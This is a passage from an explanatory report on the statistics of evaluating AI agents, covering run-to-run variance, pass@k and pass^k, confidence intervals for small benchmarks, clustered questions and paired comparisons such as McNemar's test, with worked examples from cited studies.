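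Gupta, Bhatia and Li looked for the first point where two runs differed and found that it was most often in the searches. Zhai and colleagues measured how much randomness in each module affected the final output. The two findings are compatible, because runs could differ first in their searches even if randomness in the agent's reasoning affects the output more.

### Findings and citations

Zhai and colleagues also compared the findings (individual factual claims) and the cited web pages in each report. For two lists of equal length, their measure is the share of one list that is missing from the other. It averaged 0.76 for findings and 0.44 for citations, so about a quarter of one run's findings appeared in another run, compared with more than half of its citations. They conclude that the agent found fairly consistent sources but drew different facts from them.

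*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (Pykälä and Kaski, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Pykälä and Kaski gave Google's Deep Research agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times, then compared the citations and the named things, such as organisations and products, in its reports. They measured the overlap between two reports by dividing the number of items they shared by the number of distinct items across both. The median was 0.12 for named things and just over 0.01 for citations.

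For lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.12 on Pykälä and Kaski's measure means that about 21% of the items in one report also appear in the other. That is close to the 24% for findings in the experiment by Zhai and colleagues. The two studies differ more in their citations. A typical report in Pykälä and Kaski's study cited 79 pages, and two reports shared only about two of them. Zhai and colleagues' agent cited six or seven pages, mostly the same ones each time.

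The type of question probably explains much of this. A question with one short answer may have only a few useful sources, while thousands of pages could support a general report on cybersecurity. But Pykälä and Kaski tested only one question and counted two addresses for the same document as different citations, so their results can't show how much citations usually vary.

### pass@k and pass^k

Accuracy, or pass@1, covers a single attempt. Two other measures describe what happens over several attempts:

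- pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
- pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

Suppose an agent has made *n* attempts at a question and *c* of them were correct. Let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. Bjarnason and colleagues use these estimates:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

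The fraction in the pass@*k* formula is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures, and the fraction in the pass^*k* formula is the share that contain only successes.

For example, if an agent succeeds in six of ten attempts, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three. Four of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. The gap widens as *k* grows:

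| *k* | pass@*k* | pass^*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.4% |

The estimate is 100% because the agent failed only four times, so every group of five recorded attempts includes at least one success. Five new attempts could still all fail. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the formula uses groups of past attempts to estimate the result of future ones. The estimate for a single question can be wrong, but it is right on average over many repeats of the experiment.

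*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a simpler formula for pass^*k*, (*c*/*n*)^*k*, which gives 21.6% for three attempts in the example instead of 16.7%. On average, this formula overestimates pass^*k*. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and a team runs it twice. The agent succeeds twice in a quarter of such experiments, once in half of them and never in the rest. The simpler formula gives 100%, 25% and 0% for these outcomes, a weighted average of 37.5%. The formula based on groups gives 100%, 0% and 0%, a weighted average of 25%.

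This choice affects published results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks and used the simpler formula. It reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The reported figure is higher because the simpler formula counts tasks with occasional failures as partial successes. A task with 19 successes, for example, counts as 36% of a success.

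### Which claim each number supports

In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving a task in a single run (pass@1). Over five runs, the chance that at least one was correct was 52.9% (pass@5), and the chance that all five were correct was 15.5% (pass^5). A user should expect similar rates on similar tasks.

Together, the figures also show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent had a 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves many others. A team therefore can't calculate pass@5 and pass^5 from a benchmark's overall accuracy, and has to estimate them for each task and then average the results.

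In five attempts, the agent is expected to fail every time on 47.1% of tasks, succeed every time on 15.5%, and have mixed results on the other 37.4%. That 37.4% implies that two single runs would disagree on 15% to 20% of tasks, or 75 to 100 out of 500. The overall score usually changes by only a point or two between runs because about as many tasks go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

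Agents can also rank differently on the three measures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20. Kimi K3 might suit someone who can retry a task and check the results, but Claude Opus 5 is the better choice for someone who needs the same task to work every day.

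### When extra attempts help a user

A high pass@*k* helps users only if they can recognise the correct attempt. In a benchmark, the label or the hidden tests identify it. A programmer may have good tests, but rarely the benchmark's own, so even DeepSWE-preview's 52.9% is more than most users could get from five attempts.

BrowseComp questions are well suited to retries because a proposed answer is easy to confirm. A user with five different names for the botanist could check each one against her obituary. Lists are harder to confirm, because if five attempts return five different lists of countries, the user can check every country listed but may not notice one that is missing from all five.

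A user who can't check the answers could take the most common one. This helps if the agent is usually right on a question and hurts if it usually makes the same mistake. If the agent has a 60% chance of success, the majority of three attempts is right 65% of the time. If it has a 30% chance and gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails, the majority is right only 22% of the time. In Mehta's experiment these effects nearly cancelled out, and taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points.

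Agreement between runs was more useful for judging when to trust an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama were right 87% to 88% of the time when three runs agreed, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. The three runs agreed on only 54% to 62% of the questions, so the user would have to research the rest some other way. Agreement helped Gemini 3 Pro much less, raising its accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent followed nearly the same path every time and the majority answer was wrong, so more runs are unlikely to reveal these errors.

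## How much uncertainty a small set of questions leaves

Running an agent many times shows how much its score varies on the same questions, but not how it would have scored on different questions of the same kind. GAIA's hardest level has only 26 public questions, few enough that the choice of questions can affect the score more than chance differences between runs.

### The variance of a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an endless supply of similar questions. The agent's chance of answering a question correctly, *p*, is high for easy questions and low for hard ones. Its accuracy, *m*, is the average of *p* over the whole supply.

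Suppose a team draws *n* questions and gives the agent *T* attempts at each. The score can differ from *m* because the team happened to draw easy or hard questions, or because the agent was lucky or unlucky on its attempts. Statisticians combine these errors using the variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of unrelated errors add up.

- The between-question variance, *B*, is the variance of *p* from one question to another.
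- The within-question variance, *W*, is the variance between attempts at the same question. An attempt that scores 1 with chance *p* and 0 otherwise has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and *W* is the average of this over all questions.

Averaging *T* attempts at a question divides *W* by *T*. It leaves *B* unchanged, because a hard question is just as hard on every attempt. Averaging over *n* questions then divides both parts by *n*, so

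variance of the score = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nT*).

The standard error is the square root of this.

For right-or-wrong marks, *B* and *W* always add up to *m*(1 − *m*). Suppose an agent has a 100% chance of answering one question correctly, 50% on another and 0% on a third, so *m* is 0.5. The squared distances of these chances from 0.5 are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, so *B* is 0.167. The values of *p*(1 − *p*) are 0, 0.25 and 0, so *W* is 0.083. The total is 0.25, which is 0.5 × 0.5. In general, *B* is the average of *p*² minus *m*², and *W* is *m* minus the average of *p*². Adding them cancels the average of *p*² and leaves *m* − *m*², which equals *m*(1 − *m*).

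With one attempt at each question, the variance of the score is therefore *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*, however it divides between *B* and *W*. A single run is enough to estimate how far the score may be from the agent's accuracy on questions of this kind, but not how much the score would change in another run on the same questions, because that depends on *W* alone.

When answers can earn partial credit, a team should calculate the variance from the scores themselves. Miller notes that *m*(1 − *m*) tends to overstate the variance of fractional scores such as F1.

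### Accuracy on these questions or on questions like them

Which part of the variance matters depends on what the score is for. A team that wants to know whether an update broke its agent may care only about the expected score on the questions in its test. Those questions are fixed, so *B* drops out and the variance is *W*/(*nT*). Someone choosing an agent for their own research cares about questions that aren't in the benchmark, so both parts matter.

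According to the news site Executive Gov, the US standards agency NIST calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators rarely say which one their published scores estimate, although the margins of error can be very different.

Estimating generalized accuracy also requires assuming that the questions are a random sample of all possible questions, which is never quite true and isn't true of GAIA. The interval describes uncertainty about questions that the same people might have written in the same way. A user's own questions may differ from those in ways that no formula accounts for.

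### GPT-5 on 26 questions

Mustahsan and colleagues gave GPT-5 with web search 64 attempts at each of the 26 public Level 3 questions in GAIA. It answered correctly in 44.2% of attempts. The between-question variance was 0.160, and the other published figures imply a within-question variance of about 0.094. These add up to 0.254, slightly more than 0.442 × 0.558 = 0.247, because the usual variance estimate divides by one less than the number of observations.

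On the same 26 questions, scores from single runs have a standard deviation of √(0.094/26), or about 6 percentage points, so one team could easily report 38% and another 50% for the same agent.

The table shows how far a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors) extends on each side of the score. The last column shows the same distance calculated as if every attempt were at a different question.

| Attempts per question | Total attempts | For these 26 questions | For questions of this kind | Treating all attempts as independent |
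|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 11.8 points | 19.4 points | 19.4 points |
| 4 | 104 | 5.9 | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| 16 | 416 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 64 | 1,664 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 2.4 |

GPT-5 attempted each question 64 times, so the team knows its expected score on these 26 questions to within 1.5 points. But its accuracy on similar questions could still be anywhere from about 29% to 60%. Even unlimited attempts would hardly narrow that range, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having only 26 questions.

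A margin of 2.4 points is far too small for estimating accuracy on questions of this kind, and too large for accuracy on these 26 alone. Mustahsan and colleagues print the formula that produces it, but the interval they report for GPT-5 is 28.1% to 60.4%, about 16 points on each side. That matches a calculation from the 26 question averages, with a multiplier of 2.06 instead of 1.96 to allow for the small number of questions. Readers who use the printed formula will get an interval nearly seven times too narrow for questions of this kind.

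Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same mistake on programming problems. They tested 16 models on 99 problems, running each of two prompts five times. For the typical model, pooling the five runs of one prompt gave an interval half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

### The same arithmetic on 500 tasks

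If an agent had the same within-question variance of 0.094 on 500 tasks, the standard deviation of its score between runs would be √(0.094/500), or about 1.4 percentage points.

That prediction is close to the median of 1.5 points for the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, but the match is partly luck, because the variance came from a different agent doing different work. A better check uses DeepSWE-preview's own results in the R2E-Gym harness, where two runs should disagree on 15% to 20% of the tasks. The chance that two attempts at a question get different marks is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *W* is half the average disagreement, or 0.075 to 0.10. This gives a predicted standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with the observed 1.5.

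For these agents, randomness within each attempt is therefore enough to explain most of the variation between runs, even without an outage or other event that affects many tasks at once.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy. It is the share of the variance in individual marks that comes from differences between questions:

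intraclass correlation = *B* / (*B* + *W*).

The intraclass correlation equals 1 if the agent always succeeds on some questions and always fails on the rest, and 0 if it has the same chance of success on every question. Thresholds based on a guideline from medical research classify reliability as good at 0.75 or above, moderate from 0.50 to 0.75, and poor below 0.50.

The study tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on all 165 public GAIA questions, and eight set-ups, some without web search, on 50 questions from FRAMES. Each agent attempted each question 64 times, and o4-mini graded the answers. On GAIA Levels 1, 2 and 3, the intraclass correlation was 0.774, 0.745 and 0.629 for GPT-5, and 0.561, 0.662 and 0.304 for GPT-4o. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.496 for GPT-5 to 0.735 for GPT-4o with search.

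Mustahsan and colleagues also tested a dedicated research agent, o4-mini deep research, with only eight attempts per question because of the cost. Its intraclass correlation was 0.621 on GAIA and 0.664 on 100 FRAMES questions, in the same range as the others.

They interpret GPT-4o's intraclass correlation of 0.304 at Level 3 to mean that its single-run results are essentially unreliable. But the intraclass correlation depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, as well as on how consistent the agent is. If an agent has a 90% chance of answering each question in a set correctly, *B* is 0, *W* is 0.09 and the intraclass correlation is 0. If half the questions are replaced with ones it has a 10% chance of answering correctly, *W* is still 0.09, because the agent is just as predictable on a question it nearly always fails, while *B* rises to 0.16 and the intraclass correlation to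 0.64.

The table compares the intraclass correlation with a more direct measure of consistency, the chance that two attempts at the same question get different marks. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and intraclass correlation.

| Agent and questions | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Within-question variance | Chance of different marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA Level 3 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 | 19% |
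| GPT-4o with search, GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 | 9% |
| GPT-5 with search, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.09 | 18% |
| GPT-4o with search, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.06 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B without search, FRAMES | 34.2% | 0.617 | 0.09 | 18% |

On GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o has a lower intraclass correlation than GPT-5, even though its marks change half as often. GPT-4o is right only 6.6% of the time and fails most questions on nearly every attempt, so its chances of success can't differ much between questions. This makes *B* so small that even a small *W* is large by comparison. GPT-4o's score varies by about 4 points between single runs, less than GPT-5's 6 points but large relative to a score of 6.6%.

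On FRAMES, GPT-5 and Qwen3 are about equally consistent by the direct measure, although their intraclass correlations are 0.496 and 0.617. GPT-5 is less consistent than GPT-4o on FRAMES, but much of the gap between their intraclass correlations arises because GPT-5's between-question variance is half of GPT-4o's.

These results also undermine Mustahsan and colleagues' proposed rule of trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation improves too. GPT-5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o on FRAMES but had a lower intraclass correlation. Judging whether that gain is real requires the standard error of the difference, which the intraclass correlation doesn't measure. Publishing *B* and *W* themselves is more useful, since readers can calculate everything else from them.

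### How many attempts it takes to estimate the variances

In the same study, the intraclass correlation fell as the number of attempts per question grew. For GPT-5 at Level 3, it was 0.686 with two attempts, 0.658 with four and 0.629 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute this to the estimates stabilizing, and they recommend 8 to 16 attempts for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

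The estimates drift downward as attempts increase because the paper uses the variance of the question averages to estimate *B*. Luck also affects those averages, so their variance is *B* + *W*/*T*, and the extra term shrinks with more attempts. Putting *B* = 0.158 and *W* = 0.094 into the formula with this error included gives 0.686 for two attempts and 0.659 for four, both within 0.001 of the published values.

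Zhou and colleagues avoid the error by subtracting *W*/*T* from the variance of the question averages. To test how well a small pilot works, they estimated the intraclass correlation from two or three runs on half the problems and compared it with the value on the other half. The typical error was 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08, because the two halves contained different problems. With the subtraction, two or three runs are therefore enough for most purposes.

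### Questions that share a source

The variance formula assumes that the questions are drawn independently. Suppose ten questions in a benchmark all depend on the same archive of obituaries. If the agent's tools can't read the archive, the agent fails all ten. They therefore give much less information about the agent than ten questions from ten different sources.

Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If each source has *g* questions and ρ is the intraclass correlation between questions from the same source, the variance of the score is larger than for unrelated questions by a factor of

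1 + (*g* − 1)ρ,

known as the design effect. With 100 questions, five per source and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3. The 100 questions are worth about 33 unrelated ones, and the interval is 73% wider than the simple formula suggests.

Repeated attempts at one question also form a cluster. For GPT-5 at Level 3, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.629, or about 41. Its 1,664 attempts therefore give about as much information as one attempt at each of 41 different questions. Multiplying the false margin of 2.4 points by the square root of 41 gives 15.4, the correct margin from the earlier table.

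When the groups are unequal, Miller recommends the clustered standard error. For every pair of questions in the same group, a program subtracts the overall score from each mark and multiplies the two differences. It adds up these products, divides the sum by *n*², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If the agent tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

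Miller calculated both ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

Qiu (2026) tested the effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by drawing 100 problems at a time from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates. Problems from the same template have different names and numbers but need the same reasoning.

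| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Share of ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary interval had nearly the same width in every row, so a reader could not tell from it that the last score was much less certain than the first.

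Other benchmarks have much weaker clusters. In the SWE-bench Verified coding tasks, Qiu found that differences between software projects typically accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in results. Taking 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Questions for research agents could fall anywhere between these cases. Questions from one statistical database may share an obstacle, such as a page the agent can't operate, while questions about unrelated people and events probably share few obstacles.

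The clustered standard error needs a fair number of groups to work. Qiu tried a similar method that estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, they contained it 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, since a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For accuracy on a single attempt, these wider intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

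### Intervals for small question sets

Even with unrelated questions, the usual interval, called the Wald interval, can fail when there are few of them. It is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that scores from repeated tests would follow a bell curve, and it uses a standard error calculated from the observed score. Both approximations work well with thousands of questions.

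In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the bell curve, for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests so that they knew each agent's true accuracy. In the simplest experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies evenly from between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of marks at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 sets in all. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

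With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the marks, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even on small sets.

A 95% Wald interval contains the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on average, but much less often when that accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the interval contains the truth about 94% of the time, which is good enough for most purposes. With a true accuracy of 98%, it does so only 87% of the time. An agent that good gets all 100 questions right 13% of the time, and the estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true accuracy.

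The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of from the score. It includes every accuracy *a* for which the score *s* is within 1.96 standard errors:

|*s* − *a*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

Suppose an agent gets 20 out of 20, so *s* is 1. Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* gives 1 − *a* ≤ 0.192*a*, so *a* must be at least 1/1.192, and the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. A lower limit below 100% is sensible, because an agent with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

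The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Updating this with *S* correct answers out of *n* gives a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*) distribution for the true accuracy, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. Unlike the other two intervals, it can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, given the starting assumption.

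| Result | Wald | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| 2 of 26 | −2.6% to 17.9% | 2.1% to 24.1% | 2.4% to 24.3% |
| 30 of 50 | 46.4% to 73.6% | 46.2% to 72.4% | 46.1% to 72.4% |

The Wald interval has zero width for a perfect score. For 2 correct answers out of 26, about what GPT-4o scores in one run on GAIA Level 3, it includes negative values, which are impossible. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in published results from a 20-question test by the software company LangChain, in which agents spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. For 30 correct answers out of 50, the three intervals are nearly the same.

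Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem. This seems to conflict with Bowyer and colleagues' advice, but the two papers mostly concern different benchmarks. The choice of interval hardly matters for scores near 66% on DeepSearchQA's 900 questions, but it does matter for GAIA Level 3 and for any score close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of questions above which the Wald interval is safe. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate and no worse on large sets, a team has little reason to use the Wald interval for a single run.

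None of the intervals in the table should be used for pooled attempts. Entering GPT-5's 1,664 attempts into the Wilson formula would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. For repeated attempts or clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. In their simulations of clustered questions, this model was the only method with the right coverage at every size they tried.

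### More questions or more attempts

If a team has a fixed number of attempts and plenty of unused questions, it can best estimate accuracy on questions of this kind by trying as many questions as possible once each. Each new question shrinks the first part of the variance, *B*/*n*, while the second part, *W*/(*nT*), depends only on the total number of attempts. If GPT-5 had made its 1,664 attempts at 1,664 different questions of the same kind, the margin of 2.4 points would have been correct.

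Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested this advice with search agents. They compared an agent that plans all its searches in advance with one that adjusts them as results come in, and measured the standard error of the difference in their F1 scores. Three designs used nearly the same number of tokens, about 34 million each:

| Questions | Searches of the web per question | Answers written from each set of documents | Standard error |
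|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

A "search" here is a full sequence of four queries. Using more questions reduced the standard error by 13% compared with searching a third time, and by 33% compared with writing five answers. The advantage over five answers was unclear in terms of money, because the 446-question design made 5,435 search requests and the 174-question design made only 2,128.

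Once a team has used every question, it can reduce the error only by running more attempts, which can at most remove *W*. Zhou and colleagues give the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance as 1 + *W*/*B*. This factor is 1.59 for GPT-5 at Level 3, so no number of attempts can make the interval more than about 21% narrower. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. Their models got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems, which left little variation between runs to average out. In an example from Miller, where the chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, repetition can narrow the interval by up to 42%.

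Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for more attempts. In Miller's example, suppose each question has two possible answers and the model always gives the more likely one at temperature 0. The model then always succeeds on a question where it had a 70% chance of success, and always fails where it had a 30% chance. *W* falls from 1/6 to 0, but *B* rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run stays the same, and repetition can no longer reduce it. Similarly, Ning and colleagues found that when the model answered from fixed documents, temperature 0 reduced disagreement between its answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of their comparison stayed at about 2.4 points.

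New questions also cost money to write and check. If a question costs *c* and an attempt costs *d*, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of attempts per question is

√(*W*/*B* × *c*/*d*).

Suppose a sound question costs $100, an attempt costs $4, and the variances are those of GPT-5 at Level 3. The formula then gives 3.8 attempts per question, or about four. With $5,000, the team could write 43 questions and make four attempts at each, for a margin of 12.8 points. One attempt at each of 48 questions would give a margin of 14.3 points, and 16 attempts at each of 30 questions would give 14.6. The margin therefore changes little as long as the number of attempts is close to four.

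The priorities change if the team wants only the expected score on a fixed benchmark. It should run every question at least once, because skipping some brings back part of the between-question variance. If it runs *n* of the benchmark's *N* questions, chosen at random, this adds roughly (*B*/*n*)(1 − *n*/*N*) to the variance of the score. Mustahsan and colleagues used 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions, so the factor 1 − *n*/*N* reduces the between-question part by only 6%. Once the team has run every question, each further attempt reduces the remaining uncertainty. To estimate GPT-5's expected score with a standard error of one point, a team would need about 36 attempts at each of the 26 GAIA questions, but only two runs of a 500-question benchmark with the same within-question variance.

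A team with a small budget can also make better use of the runs it has. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses how often runs of the same task disagree to build intervals for the full benchmark score. The method was tested in a replay of results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs for each model set-up. Its intervals were narrower than those from a uniform baseline in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction in width of 31%.

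## How to tell whether one agent is better than another

People often compare two agents by checking whether the 95% intervals around their scores overlap, but an overlap doesn't settle whether one agent is better. Suppose agents A and B each try the same 100 questions once, and A gets 64 right while B gets 56. A's interval runs from 54.6% to 73.4%, which overlaps with B's, from 46.3% to 65.7%.

Requiring that the two scores' 95% intervals not overlap is too strict a test, even when the agents try different questions. The errors in the two scores are then unrelated, so their variances add. If each score has a standard error of *s*, the gap between them has a standard error of √2 × *s*. The 95% interval for the gap therefore excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or about 2.77*s*, but the intervals for the two scores overlap until the gap reaches 3.92*s*.

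When the agents try the same questions, a team can also compare which questions each agent got right.

### Comparing the agents question by question

Suppose the marks in the example break down like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 50 | 14 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 30 |

A paired comparison subtracts B's mark from A's on each question. The difference is +1 on the 14 questions that only A got right, −1 on the 6 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 80. The average difference is 0.08, or 8 points.

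The variance of these differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, which is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.194. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.4 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.6 to 16.6 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be 6.9 points and the interval would run from −5.5 to 21.5.

Pairing helps because hard questions tend to be hard for both agents. A's chance of success on a question is *m*_A + *h* + *u*, where *m*_A is A's overall accuracy, *h* is how much easier or harder than average the question is for both agents, and *u* is how much it suits A in particular. B's chance is *m*_B + *h* + *v*, where *m*_B and *v* are the same quantities for B. Subtracting B's chance from A's leaves (*m*_A − *m*_B) + (*u* − *v*), because *h* cancels. A set that happens to contain many hard questions therefore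 lowers both scores but hardly changes the gap.

Luck on individual attempts doesn't cancel, because the two agents' attempts are unrelated. With one attempt each at *n* questions, the variance of the gap is

(*D* + *W*_A + *W*_B) / *n*,

where *W*_A and *W*_B are the agents' within-question variances and *D* is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between their chances of success. In terms of the between-question variances, *D* = *B*_A + *B*_B − 2 × covariance. The more the agents agree on which questions are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller *D*.

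Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired gap between two models was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If the two models' scores were unrelated, it would be 1.41 times as large. Readers can use this result to check a gap when a paper publishes only the two scores. On DeepSearchQA's 900 questions, for example, two agents scoring near 66% would need to differ by about three points for the gap to be statistically significant. The rule comes mainly from mathematics, coding and knowledge tests, so it is only a rough guide for research agents.

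### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the agents disagree. If A and B were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. In the example, 14 of the 20 disagreements favour A. The chance of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is 5.8%. The *p*-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction, which is twice that, or about 0.12. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the *p*-value is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant.

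A *p*-value of 0.12 means that equally accurate agents would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. It is not the probability that the agents are equal. The interval from −0.6 to 16.6 may look closer to significance because it relies on a bell curve, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. The exact test counts the possible splits directly and is more conservative with so few disagreements.

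The same gap can be significant if the agents disagree on fewer questions. *Regimes* (2026) tested a system for automatically improving an agent and also found a gain of 8 points on 100 questions, but its interval ran from 2 to 15 points. An interval that narrow implies that the original and improved agents disagreed on only about a dozen questions. If, for example, only the improved agent was right on 10 of them and only the original on 2, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of 0.04.

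The test also cannot detect small gaps on a small benchmark. Even if every disagreement favours one agent, a significant result needs at least six of them, because five give a *p*-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03. Six questions amount to 3.6 percentage points on GAIA's 165 public questions and 23 points on the 26 at Level 3.

Real agents need a larger gap, because the lower-scoring agent also gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a public leaderboard with detailed records of agents' attempts on several benchmarks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) used these records to compare 35 sets of GAIA results and could not separate 32% of the pairs. It estimates that two agents would have to differ by 13.3 points on GAIA for a test to find a significant difference 80% of the time.

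Failing to find a difference between two agents is not evidence that they are equally good. The 90% interval for the gap lay entirely within 10 points of zero for only 11% of the GAIA pairs. *p*-values from a small set of questions leave the same doubt. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tested models on 268 research questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 (20.1%) was significantly better than GPT-5.2 (10.6%), but not significantly better than Gemini Flash (18.4%). Opus may still be better than Gemini, but finding out would take more questions.

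A paired test can also reveal a problem with a headline score. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that 21.4% of Gemini's answers met experts' criteria for acceptance, compared with 9.5% for each of two rivals. On the 70 prompts with grades for all three agents, the disagreements between each pair were evenly split, so all three agents scored the same. Gemini's 12-point lead therefore presumably comes from prompts outside those 70.

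### The bootstrap and repeated attempts

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula for the variance. For the example, a program would:

1. draw 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats;
2. take both agents' marks on each question drawn and calculate the gap;
3. repeat this 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the gaps.

The bootstrap must resample both agents' marks on each question together, or it loses the benefit of pairing. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the variance formula and the large-sample version of McNemar's test all give nearly the same answer. Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small question sets, bootstrap and bell-curve intervals are too narrow for differences between paired scores, as they are for single scores. A Bayesian model of the paired marks did much better.

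If each agent makes several attempts at a question, a team should average each agent's marks on that question and subtract one average from the other. This gives one difference per question, and the same formula as before applies. A bootstrap draws each question with all its attempts. The agents don't need the same number of attempts. Matching A's first attempt with B's first attempt has no value, because the order of attempts is arbitrary.

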